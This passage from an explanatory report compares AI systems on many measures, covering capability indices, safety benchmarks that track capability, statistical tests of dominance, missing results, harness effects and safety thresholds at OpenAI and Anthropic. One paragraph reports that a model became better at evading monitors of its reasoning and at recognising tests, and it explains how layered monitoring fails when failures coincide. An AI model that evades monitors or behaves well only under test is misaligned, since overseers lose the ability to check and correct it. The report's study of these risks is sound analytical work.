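A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the values that minimise the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The paper's data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. Models that took several of the same tests make it possible to compare the rest.

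Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty does not change any expected score. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande at 0 and its slope at 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Suppose a new system scores 73% on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2. Ignoring the penalty, its estimated capability would be about 2.5, and its expected score on a benchmark with difficulty 3 and slope 4 would be 12%. The estimate assumes the system has no unusual strengths or weaknesses. Epoch AI requires at least four scores before it publishes an index value, and it notes that a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very good in its own field. When Ho and colleagues lowered their own minimum number of scores, more models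 had surprisingly high or low estimates.

Four scores are also less informative when they are close to 0% or 100%, because systems with very different capabilities get almost the same score there. Four nearly perfect results on easy tests would leave a system's capability very uncertain.

The formula's predictions were fairly good for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where it explained 81% of the variance on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks. If a model has a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160, it does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. The general index is of little use for judging safety, because none of the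 38 benchmarks tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

The distances between systems on the scale are harder to defend than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that questions about the speed of AI progress require a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, and that scores which only preserve order don't provide one. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as their curve, so the data alone don't determine the shape of the scale. The choice of shape has little effect on how systems rank, but it could affect a claim that progress has doubled in speed.

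### Safety benchmarks that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. If the benchmarks don't, a developer can train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this practice safetywashing.

They ran PCA on 12 capability benchmarks and used each model's position on the first component as its capability score. This component explained 70.8% of the variance for their 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

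| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks on refusals | −0.28 |
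| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks closely track capability. For comparison, they report an average correlation of 0.675 among the capability benchmarks, and they call any correlation below 0.40 low. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with true values from about 0.02 to 0.68, so the classifications at the extremes of the table are much more reliable than those near the 0.40 boundary.

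What a measure captures can depend more on how it is scored than on the quality it is named for. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so it mixes calibration with accuracy.

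WMDP adds little information about these models beyond their capability. Its correlation with capability is −0.86, which makes its scores about as predictable from capability as a correlation of 0.86 would. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because more capable models do worse on it, and it is a useful reminder that greater capability brings greater danger.

A high correlation between safety and capability scores undermines the claim that a higher safety score shows special work on safety. The safety quality can still be important, because people are better off with a model that, for example, repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause.

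The results also depend on the models. In the larger collection that Federiakin analysed, the general factor explained only 43% of the variance in TruthfulQA scores, the lowest share among the six benchmarks. The two studies use different statistics, but the gap suggests that TruthfulQA tracks capability less closely than the figure of 0.81 implies. Ren and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as Llama-3 70B, and they advise developers to reassess safety benchmarks regularly as training techniques change.

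### Which measures can be dropped?

Optimisation researchers have another way to shorten a table, called objective reduction. They can drop a measure if doing so leaves the dominance relation between every pair of systems unchanged. On measures 1 to 4, B and C each dominate E, and there are no other dominance relations. Dropping truthfulness changes none of this, so truthfulness is redundant in this sense. Dropping refusals would make A dominate E, and dropping the measure for answering harmless requests would make B, C and E all dominate D, so those two measures must stay.

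Dropping task success also leaves the shortlist unchanged, even though it correlates only weakly with each of the other three measures. Whenever neither of two systems dominates the other, each still beats the other on at least one of those three. But task success and truthfulness cannot both be dropped, because D would then dominate A. Even dropping task success alone would be a strange choice, because objective reduction preserves the shortlist but not the reasons for choosing from it, and a buyer would no longer see A's main advantage.

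A cruder rule is to drop the measure with the lowest variance because it barely distinguishes the systems. In the example, this also removes truthfulness, which has a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for the other three.

Both rules can fail on a rare but grave hazard. Suppose evaluators add a measure of how often a system refuses to help make a biological weapon. Four systems score 1.00 and the fifth scores 0.95. The standard deviation is only 0.02, so the low-variance rule would drop this measure before any other, no matter which system had the lower score.

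Objective reduction does better if the failing system is B or C. If B fails, for instance, it no longer dominates E, so evaluators have to keep the measure. If A, D or E fails, all the dominance relations are the same with or without the measure, so evaluators can drop it under the rule. The problem gets worse as the number of measures grows. When there are so many that no system dominates another, evaluators can remove any measure whose absence creates no new dominance, which may be nearly all of them.

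PCA offers little protection against overlooking a hazard when nearly every system scores near the top on the test for it. Without z-scores, a measure that hardly varies has almost no influence on the first component. With z-scores, it has the same variance as every other measure, but if failures are unrelated to general ability, they end up in a small later component that analysts usually discard. In a table of 20 measures, that component would explain about 5% of the variance. Such a test would also add almost no information to the ECI, because nearly every score is at the top of the curve.

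All these methods rely on differences between systems, but a hazard test can be essential even when every system gets the same result. Even if every system passes this year, next year's model may fail. Evaluators should therefore decide which hazards to keep in the table before they look at correlations or variances.

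## What do measurement error and missing results do to the comparison?

Most of the comparisons so far have treated scores as exact and complete. But a score comes from a limited number of test questions, and a different set of questions would give a slightly different score. Pareto dominance is especially sensitive to such errors because saying that one system dominates another involves a separate claim about every measure.

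### Testing a claim of dominance

Suppose evaluators gave C and E separate random sets of 400 questions on each of measures 1 to 4. A score p from n independent yes-or-no questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two such scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On truthfulness this is √(0.75 × 0.25/400 + 0.70 × 0.30/400) = 0.032, so C's lead of 0.05 is 1.59 standard errors.

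| Measure | C's lead over E | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task success | 0.15 | 0.031 | 4.82 |
| 2. Refusal of harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.029 | 1.70 |
| 3. Answering of harmless requests | 0.15 | 0.034 | 4.44 |
| 4. Truthfulness | 0.05 | 0.032 | 1.59 |

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a lead of at least 1.645 standard errors. C's lead over E meets this threshold on the first three measures but falls just short on truthfulness, so we cannot conclude that C dominates E.

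When every test has to pass, there is no need to correct for running several of them. Researchers who run many tests usually do so by making each one stricter, because otherwise some would probably pass by luck. But if C is not really better than E on some measure, the test on that measure has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake, so the chance that all four tests pass is also at most 5%.

The drawback is lower power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real difference. If C's true leads were exactly those in the table, C would pass all four tests only about 25% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 1,250 questions per measure. Power falls further as measures are added. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is 41% with four measures and 11% with ten.

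Giving both systems the same questions is an easier way to gain statistical power. Their scores then tend to rise and fall together, so much of the error cancels in the difference. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) note in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a correlation of 0.5 between two results with similar variances cuts the standard error of their difference to about 70% of what it would be if they were uncorrelated. With that correlation, C's two narrow leads would be 2.40 and 2.24 standard errors, which would be enough to establish dominance.

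Evaluators can also test a weaker claim, for example that C is at most 0.02 worse than E on every measure. Even with separate questions, C passes this test on all four measures.

*Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020) describes another approach, by de Campos and Benavoli, for comparing two algorithms on many problems. With m measures there are 2^m possible patterns of wins and losses, such as "better, better, worse". The researchers test whether the most common pattern is really more probable than any other. The number of patterns grows from 16 with four measures to over a million with 20, and few benchmarks contain enough problems to tell that many apart.

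### Dominated systems that look non-dominated

An estimated Pareto front can mistakenly include a dominated system or exclude a non-dominated one. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) treats these errors separately. With many measures, the first error becomes very common.

With 400 questions, a measured lead has the right sign about 95% of the time if the true lead is 0.05, like C's on refusals. If one system had 20 such leads over another and the errors were independent, all 20 would have the right sign in only 0.95^20 = 36% of evaluations. In the other 64%, the weaker system would score higher on at least one measure, so it would not count as dominated. With 1,600 questions per measure, all 20 leads would have the right sign in about 99% of evaluations.

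Shan and colleagues define a "domination gap" that shows how hard a dominated model is to detect. The gap is the smallest lead that a dominating rival has over the model on any measure. If several rivals dominate the model, the gap is the largest of their smallest leads. On the raw scores, E's gap is 0.05, whether the rival is B or C. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly with one over the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples that number. Adding a measure can shrink the gap but never widen it.

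The procedure needs fewer comparisons because it stops early on the easy cases. In each round, it compares every undecided model with random opponents on each measure. Once a model's estimated gap is clearly larger than the margin of error, the procedure decides whether that model is on the front and uses later rounds for the others. It returns the correct front with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%.

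### How often a system stays on the front

Most evaluators have a finished table and cannot collect more data, but they can still use the bootstrap to report how stable the front is. A computer draws a new set of questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, then recalculates the scores and the front. It repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which a system is on the front estimates its chance of being there in a similar evaluation.

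With 400 separate questions per score, A, B, C and D would each be on the front in over 99% of resamples, and E in about 1%. The evidence that C dominates E fell short of the 5% test, but E is off the front if any system dominates it. C does so in about 91% of resamples and B in about 87%. Their narrow leads over E are on different measures, so when C fails to dominate E, B usually still does. We can therefore be more confident that at least one system dominates E than that any particular system does.

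Real fronts can be much less stable. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of shortening the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For versions of Qwen3-8B, they plotted reasoning length against safety on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Exactly the same front recurred in only 30.8% of 10,000 resamples, although its main members recurred often. Some gaps were as small as one request, with two methods giving safe responses to 65.3% and 65.0% of the requests.

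The resampling has to match how the data were collected. *STARE* (2026), which compares methods for agents that answer questions about long videos, resamples whole videos because questions about the same video are not independent, and uses the same videos for every method in each draw. Across draws, its method CASE was on the front in an average of 78.2% of the 18 combinations of agent, model and benchmark (95% interval 66.7% to 88.9%).

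Evaluators can resample the set of tests to see how much a ranking depends on which tests they chose. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), the model TGTree had the best average in 52% of resamples and Pause-2 in 42%. When the researchers removed one test, BoolQ, those shares changed to 27% for TGTree and 67% for Pause-2. Adding more questions to each test would not have resolved this disagreement.

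### Intervals for composite scores and ranks

Averaging makes some comparisons easier because errors on different measures partly cancel out. C's plain average is 0.100 higher than E's, or 6.3 standard errors, even though the same data are not enough to establish dominance. But C's lead of 0.0125 over A and B is only 0.84 standard errors, which is too small to tell which of the three has the best average.

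Longjohn and colleagues show how to put intervals on such averages, using 16 image models and the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. The top two models averaged 68.0% and 67.6%. The interval for their difference ran from −0.1 to 0.8 points, so either could be better. After rescaling the tasks to a common range, the second model led by 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 2.1. The researchers didn't have the answers to individual questions, so they simulated them from the published accuracies.

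Checking whether two models' separate 95% intervals overlap is an unreliable way to compare them, because the intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. An interval for the difference avoids this problem.

Rank intervals come from the same resamples. The top two models each had a rank interval from 1 to 2. The Rotation model stayed in sixth place by plain average, but it was the best choice when tasks with "structured" images had most of the weight. A narrow rank interval therefore doesn't show that the ranking suits a particular user.

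Longjohn and colleagues also describe a Bayesian method, which combines the results with prior assumptions about how good the models are. In their simulation, it correctly found that model B was better than model A when the bootstrap could not. However, the prior already put B ahead by 0.025 and counted as much as about 4,000 questions per task, so the example mainly shows that a correct assumption helps.

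Ackerman and colleagues offer a framework that automates the tests for several metrics. They applied it to 15 models on CrossCodeEval, a benchmark of code completion in four programming languages, with three metrics for each language. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Put the three metrics on a common scale and average them for each question.
2. Compare every pair of models within each language, using a test suited to the data. Here all models answered the same questions, so the tests are paired.
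3. Adjust the results for the number of pairs, which is 105 for 15 models.
4. Combine the four languages using the harmonic mean of their p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were really equal.

All 105 pairs differed significantly, but this doesn't mean that one model in each pair dominated the other. The first step lets a good result on one metric make up for a bad one on another, and a harmonic mean of p-values depends mostly on the smallest ones. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.004. One clear difference can therefore make a pair significant, whereas dominance requires evidence on every measure. The framework also produces a chart that colours each metric by the model it favours, so readers can see when different metrics favour different models.

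Ackerman and colleagues found nearly the same order with TOPSIS and consider this strong support for their aggregation. But both methods combine the same three metrics, so agreement between them cannot show that the metrics or their weights are right.

### Ranking systems with missing results

Tables often have gaps because a test was too expensive or a developer did not publish a result. The simplest remedy is to drop every system or measure with a gap, but this can remove the systems that a buyer wants to compare. Another is to average the available scores, but this can favour a system whose worst result is missing. If A's lowest score, for refusal, were missing, its average would rise from 0.750 to 0.800 and A would move into first place.

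Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, use ranks to fill in missing results. For each measure, they consider every complete ranking that keeps the tested systems in their observed order, and they treat all of these rankings as equally likely. Suppose X beats Y and nobody has tested Z. Z could come first, second or last, so it has a one-in-three chance of beating X and a two-in-three chance of beating Y. Himmi and colleagues add up these chances over all measures and rank the systems by Borda count.

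| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points, complete table | 8.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Borda points, A's refusal score missing | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Average, complete table | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.700 | 0.663 |
| Average of the available scores | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.700 | 0.663 |

System A stays third under this method but comes close to the lead. The method always gives an untested system the points for a middle position, which is fair only if the missing result is unrelated to the system's quality. A developer who expects its system to come last on a safety test would gain by not publishing the result.

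Himmi and colleagues tested the method on four language benchmarks by deleting scores at random. Its rankings changed less than rankings by average did. Their rank correlation with the complete-data rankings was higher by more than 0.10, especially when 5% to 40% of scores were missing. These tests measure how stable the rankings are, and deleting scores at random satisfies the method's assumption about missing data, which real gaps may not.

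They also give a margin of error for each pair of systems, √(−ln δ/(2z)), where z is the number of comparisons and δ is the accepted chance of error. For 20 measures and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.24, so one system must beat the other on about 74% of the measures for the two to count as different.

Another option is to fill the gap with the lowest and highest possible values. A's average could then be anything from 0.60 to 0.85, so A could rank anywhere from last to first. A is still on the front whatever its refusal score, because no other system matches its task success, and it would dominate E if it refused at least 75% of harmful requests. The Epoch Capabilities Index can give narrower estimates from incomplete data, but only by assuming that one general capability explains the results.

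### When the test conditions differ

Even a complete table can contain scores that are not comparable. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals a system must work out for itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

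The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The two headline scores used different levels of reasoning effort too, but the gap between the harnesses is almost as large at the same level.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
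|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At every level, the Provider Adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost. This problem would not show up in the standard errors. Running more games on the Standard harness would make the 62.7% figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 99.9%.

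According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The mismatch inflated Astra's lead from 55 points to 92.

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its products use. Such tests are relevant to people who will use those products, although OpenAI also benefits from the higher scores.

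ARC Prize now publishes both results with the harness labelled. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see how well each model works with its developer's own tools. Evaluators can also list "Astra with the Standard harness" and "Astra with the Provider Adapter" as separate systems in a table of many measures. They then need to test each set-up on the other measures, including safety, because a harness that improves a model's play may also change how it responds to harmful requests.

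## When should a safety result be a limit and not part of a total?

A system that refused only 5% of harmful requests but was perfect on measures 1, 3 and 4 would have the same plain average as C. Many people would say that such a system should not be in the running at all. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms are so serious that better results elsewhere cannot make up for them.
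2. In an average, better results elsewhere can make up for anything.
3. Measures of those harms should therefore be limits that every system has to meet, and not part of an average.

The first premise is most convincing for a small class of harms. For example, better spreadsheets for millions of customers would not make up for a man-made epidemic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One of its criteria for tracking a capability closely is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

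But a lower refusal score means a higher risk of harm, not the harm itself. People accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits whenever they drive. The premise therefore needs a further reason, such as that the risk is large or that it falls on people who get none of the benefit. The second reason often applies to AI, since a customer gains from A's task success while the victim of a crime that A helped with may never have used it. A refusal score can also understate the risk, because a criminal can ask again. If B refused each attempt with an independent probability of 0.90, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

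The second premise holds for any weighted average that gives the other measures some weight, and a heavy weight on refusals only makes such offsets rarer. If refusals had more than about 57% of the weight and the other three measures shared the rest equally, B, C and E would all rank above A and D, the same split that a limit of 0.75 would produce. But B would then rank first, although a buyer who wants the best task success among acceptable systems would be better off with C. With a limit, evaluators can exclude unacceptable systems without changing how they rank the rest.

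The premises count against averaging, but they aren't enough to show that a limit is better. A limit is an improvement only if the measure tracks the harm and somebody can justify where the limit is set.

### The case for compensation

Limits treat nearly identical systems very differently. If the limit is 0.75, a system that scores 0.74 fails even if it is excellent at everything else. Above the limit, additional refusals earn no credit, so 0.90 counts the same as 0.80. An average changes gradually in both cases, but the choice of weights in an average is arbitrary too. And if evaluators set a limit before testing, a developer cannot use a high coding score to argue for an exception.

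Refusing too much also has drawbacks. A program that refused every request would score 1.00 on measure 2 and pass any limit on it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it tightened the default restrictions on cybersecurity requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this limits some legitimate research into vulnerabilities and makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

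Evaluators can respond by adding a second limit, on answering harmless requests. If systems must score at least 0.75 on refusals and 0.65 on harmless requests, only C passes. If they must score at least 0.75 on both, none passes. A regulator may be right to reject all five, but an empty list doesn't help a buyer who has to use one of them. Limits are therefore best kept for a few grave hazards. For qualities such as speed, price and task success, it is reasonable to let a strength in one make up for a weakness in another.

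### Three rules that restrict compensation

The *epsilon-constraint method* sets a minimum score on every measure except one, then picks the system that does best on the remaining measure. For measure j, it solves

maximise xⱼ, subject to xᵢ ≥ εᵢ for every other measure i.

Here, each ε is a minimum score, not the margin used in ε-dominance. A minimum of zero leaves a measure unrestricted. In the next table, only refusals have a minimum above zero, and the goal is to maximise task success.

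| Limit on refusals | Systems that pass | Choice | Its task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, E | A | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | B, C, E | C | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | B | B | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | None | None | – |

A table like this also shows how much each limit reduces task success. The first limit lowers it by 0.10, and raising that limit to 0.85 lowers it by another 0.10.

If one system alone has the best score on the chosen measure among those that pass the limits, no other system dominates it, because a dominating system would also pass the limits and score at least as well. The method can also choose C′, which scores 0.78 on task success and 0.70 on refusals, even though no weighted average can choose it. With a refusal limit of 0.65, A fails and C′ beats B on task success.

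The *worst-score rule* ranks each system by its lowest score. Ranking by the largest shortfall from an ideal of 1 gives the same order, so C again comes first on measures 1 to 4. Nobody has to choose a limit, but the measures need a common scale on which 0.60 is equally bad for all of them. If low cost were added to the table, D would come first with 0.60 and C would drop to fourth with 0.40, because a high price would count as much as a safety failure. A system with 0.70 on all four measures would also tie with C, although C dominates it. Comparing the second-lowest scores would break that tie.

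*Lexicographic order* ranks systems on the first measure and uses the next one only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same. If refusals come first, B wins, and it would still win if it led by only 0.001 and the other system were far better on every other measure. Exact ties are rare, so the later measures rarely affect the ranking.

Ignoring small differences can produce a cycle. Suppose evaluators ignore differences in refusals of up to 0.20 and then compare task success. A beats C and C beats B on task success, but B beats A on refusals. Evaluators can avoid this by using fixed classes. If they first sort the systems into those above and below 0.75 on refusals and then compare task success, they choose C, as they would with the epsilon-constraint method. If every system falls below 0.75, however, lexicographic order still picks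 the one with the highest task success, while the epsilon-constraint method picks none.

### When a score is close to the limit

Suppose the refusal scores come from 100 test requests each and the limit is 0.75. C's standard error is then 0.04, so its score of 0.80 is only 1.25 standard errors above the limit. The choice depends on whether someone must show that a system meets the limit or show that it doesn't. The ranges below extend 1.645 standard errors either side of the score, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level in each direction.

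| System | Score | Range | Passes on its score | Shown to meet the limit | Shown to miss the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.52–0.68 | No | No | Yes |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85–0.95 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 0.80 | 0.73–0.87 | Yes | No | No |
| D | 0.70 | 0.62–0.78 | No | No | No |
| E | 0.75 | 0.68–0.82 | Yes | No | No |

If systems are chosen by score alone, or if evaluators exclude only those that have clearly failed, the buyer gets C. If developers have to show that their systems meet the limit, only B is left, and the buyer loses 0.10 of task success because the test was short. Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense for a grave hazard, because they can usually run more tests. About 175 requests would be enough to show that C meets the limit at the same score, but a system that scored 0.76 would need about 4,900.

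Repeated testing makes a limit easier to pass by luck. A system whose true refusal rate for harmful requests is 72% would pass a 75% limit on about 29% of tests with 100 requests. With five independent tests, it would have about an 80% chance of passing at least once, so evaluators should fix the number of attempts in advance. Very strict limits also need long tests. To be 95% confident that a system gives fewer than one harmful answer per 1,000 requests, evaluators would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

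### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold, and better performance brings more restrictions. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, and the 2025 text requires it to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

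In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the determinations for the next two models from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

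| Category | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

OpenAI doesn't add these results up, so weak biological capability cannot offset a Critical result in cybersecurity. But it released both models, because crossing a threshold triggers requirements rather than a ban. Within a category, safeguards can make up for a dangerous capability.

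Safeguards can also make up for one another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxing and monitoring, and says the company judges whether the combination is sufficient. This approach is sound if the layers fail independently. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would then miss only 1% together, but if both miss the same attacks, they would still miss 10%. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. He expects such monitoring to become nearly worthless where it matters most. If a model behaved well only in tests and could also evade monitors, testing and monitoring would fail together.

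The thresholds are described in words, not scores. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds" set in advance, but the final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence. For example, Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recent browser vulnerabilities, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. No model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, which had fully protected targets, yet OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. Judgement made the classification more cautious in this case, but it could make others less cautious. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee.

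The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommends in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) setting measurable thresholds and ending leadership's power to overrule the advisory group.

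Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a similar framework, and OpenAI says its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. A limit loses its main advantage over a weight if a company can move it when it gets close. The institute wants Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and to reverse the weakening of its pause commitments in version 3.0 of the policy. It finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach a red line.

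Changing a limit does not always weaken it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so its requirements have had some effect on releases.

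### AILuminate

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a safety benchmark for chat models that covers 12 categories of hazard. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a system gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, from Poor to Excellent, based on the percentage of its responses that violate a written standard. The grades are generally relative to a reference model, which combines the results of the two best open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. "Good" means competitive with the current state of the art, which may not be safe enough for a particular use.

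An overall percentage can hide a serious weakness. If every hazard had the same number of prompts, a system with 1% violations in eleven hazards and 13% in the twelfth would have 2% overall, the same as a system with 2% in each. Grades for each hazard make such weaknesses easier to see, and buyers can set their own limits on the hazards that matter most to them.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns against relying on the benchmark alone. The chat benchmark tests only single exchanges, so it does not cover hazards that develop over a longer conversation. A separate draft benchmark from MLCommons measures how much safety deteriorates when users try to get around a model's safeguards, and a good grade for ordinary use does not replace that result.

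### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies, not models. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. They gave each company a letter grade in each domain and could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, so a reviewer could treat one failure as decisive for that domain. But the overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so higher scores in other domains can offset a failed one. The table compares the overall results with those the worst-score rule would give.

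| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Z.ai failed three of the six domains but still avoided an F overall. All six companies ranked below Google DeepMind failed existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI. If companies had to pass every domain, Meta and Mistral would both fail, although Meta's overall score is four times as high as Mistral's. The average preserves that difference, which helps track improvement, but the domain grade is more useful to a reader who considers existential safety indispensable.

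*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points to another possible case of compensation. Anthropic came first even though the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a deadly strike on a school in Iran. Military use is one of nine indicators in the current harms domain, where Anthropic received a B−. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much weight each reviewer gave to military use.

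Letter grades also reintroduce the problem of arbitrary cutoffs. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and later fell to 2.28, a C. Google DeepMind's score fell further, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. Two new indicators and a new reviewer could easily account for changes of this size.

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot independently verify companies' claims and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. An F may therefore mean that a company has disclosed little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform, so a buyer who needs a limit on harmful answers still has to test the model.

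## How many measures can a reader follow?

A popular rule is that people can handle about seven things at once. It goes back to Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which reviewed psychology experiments that did not involve reading tables.

### What the memory experiments tested

In many of the experiments, people had to identify one thing at a time. In one, listeners heard a single tone and answered with the number assigned to it. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. Miller put the limit at about six pitches, five loudnesses and four strengths of salt water. Across all the qualities in his review, the limit averaged about 6.5 categories and ranged from 3 to 15.

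These limits concern how many steps people can tell apart on one scale, not how many scales they can use. People could identify more items when the items differed in more ways. They could identify 24 positions of a dot in a square, and about 150 tones that varied in six ways. However, each added attribute helped less than it would have alone.

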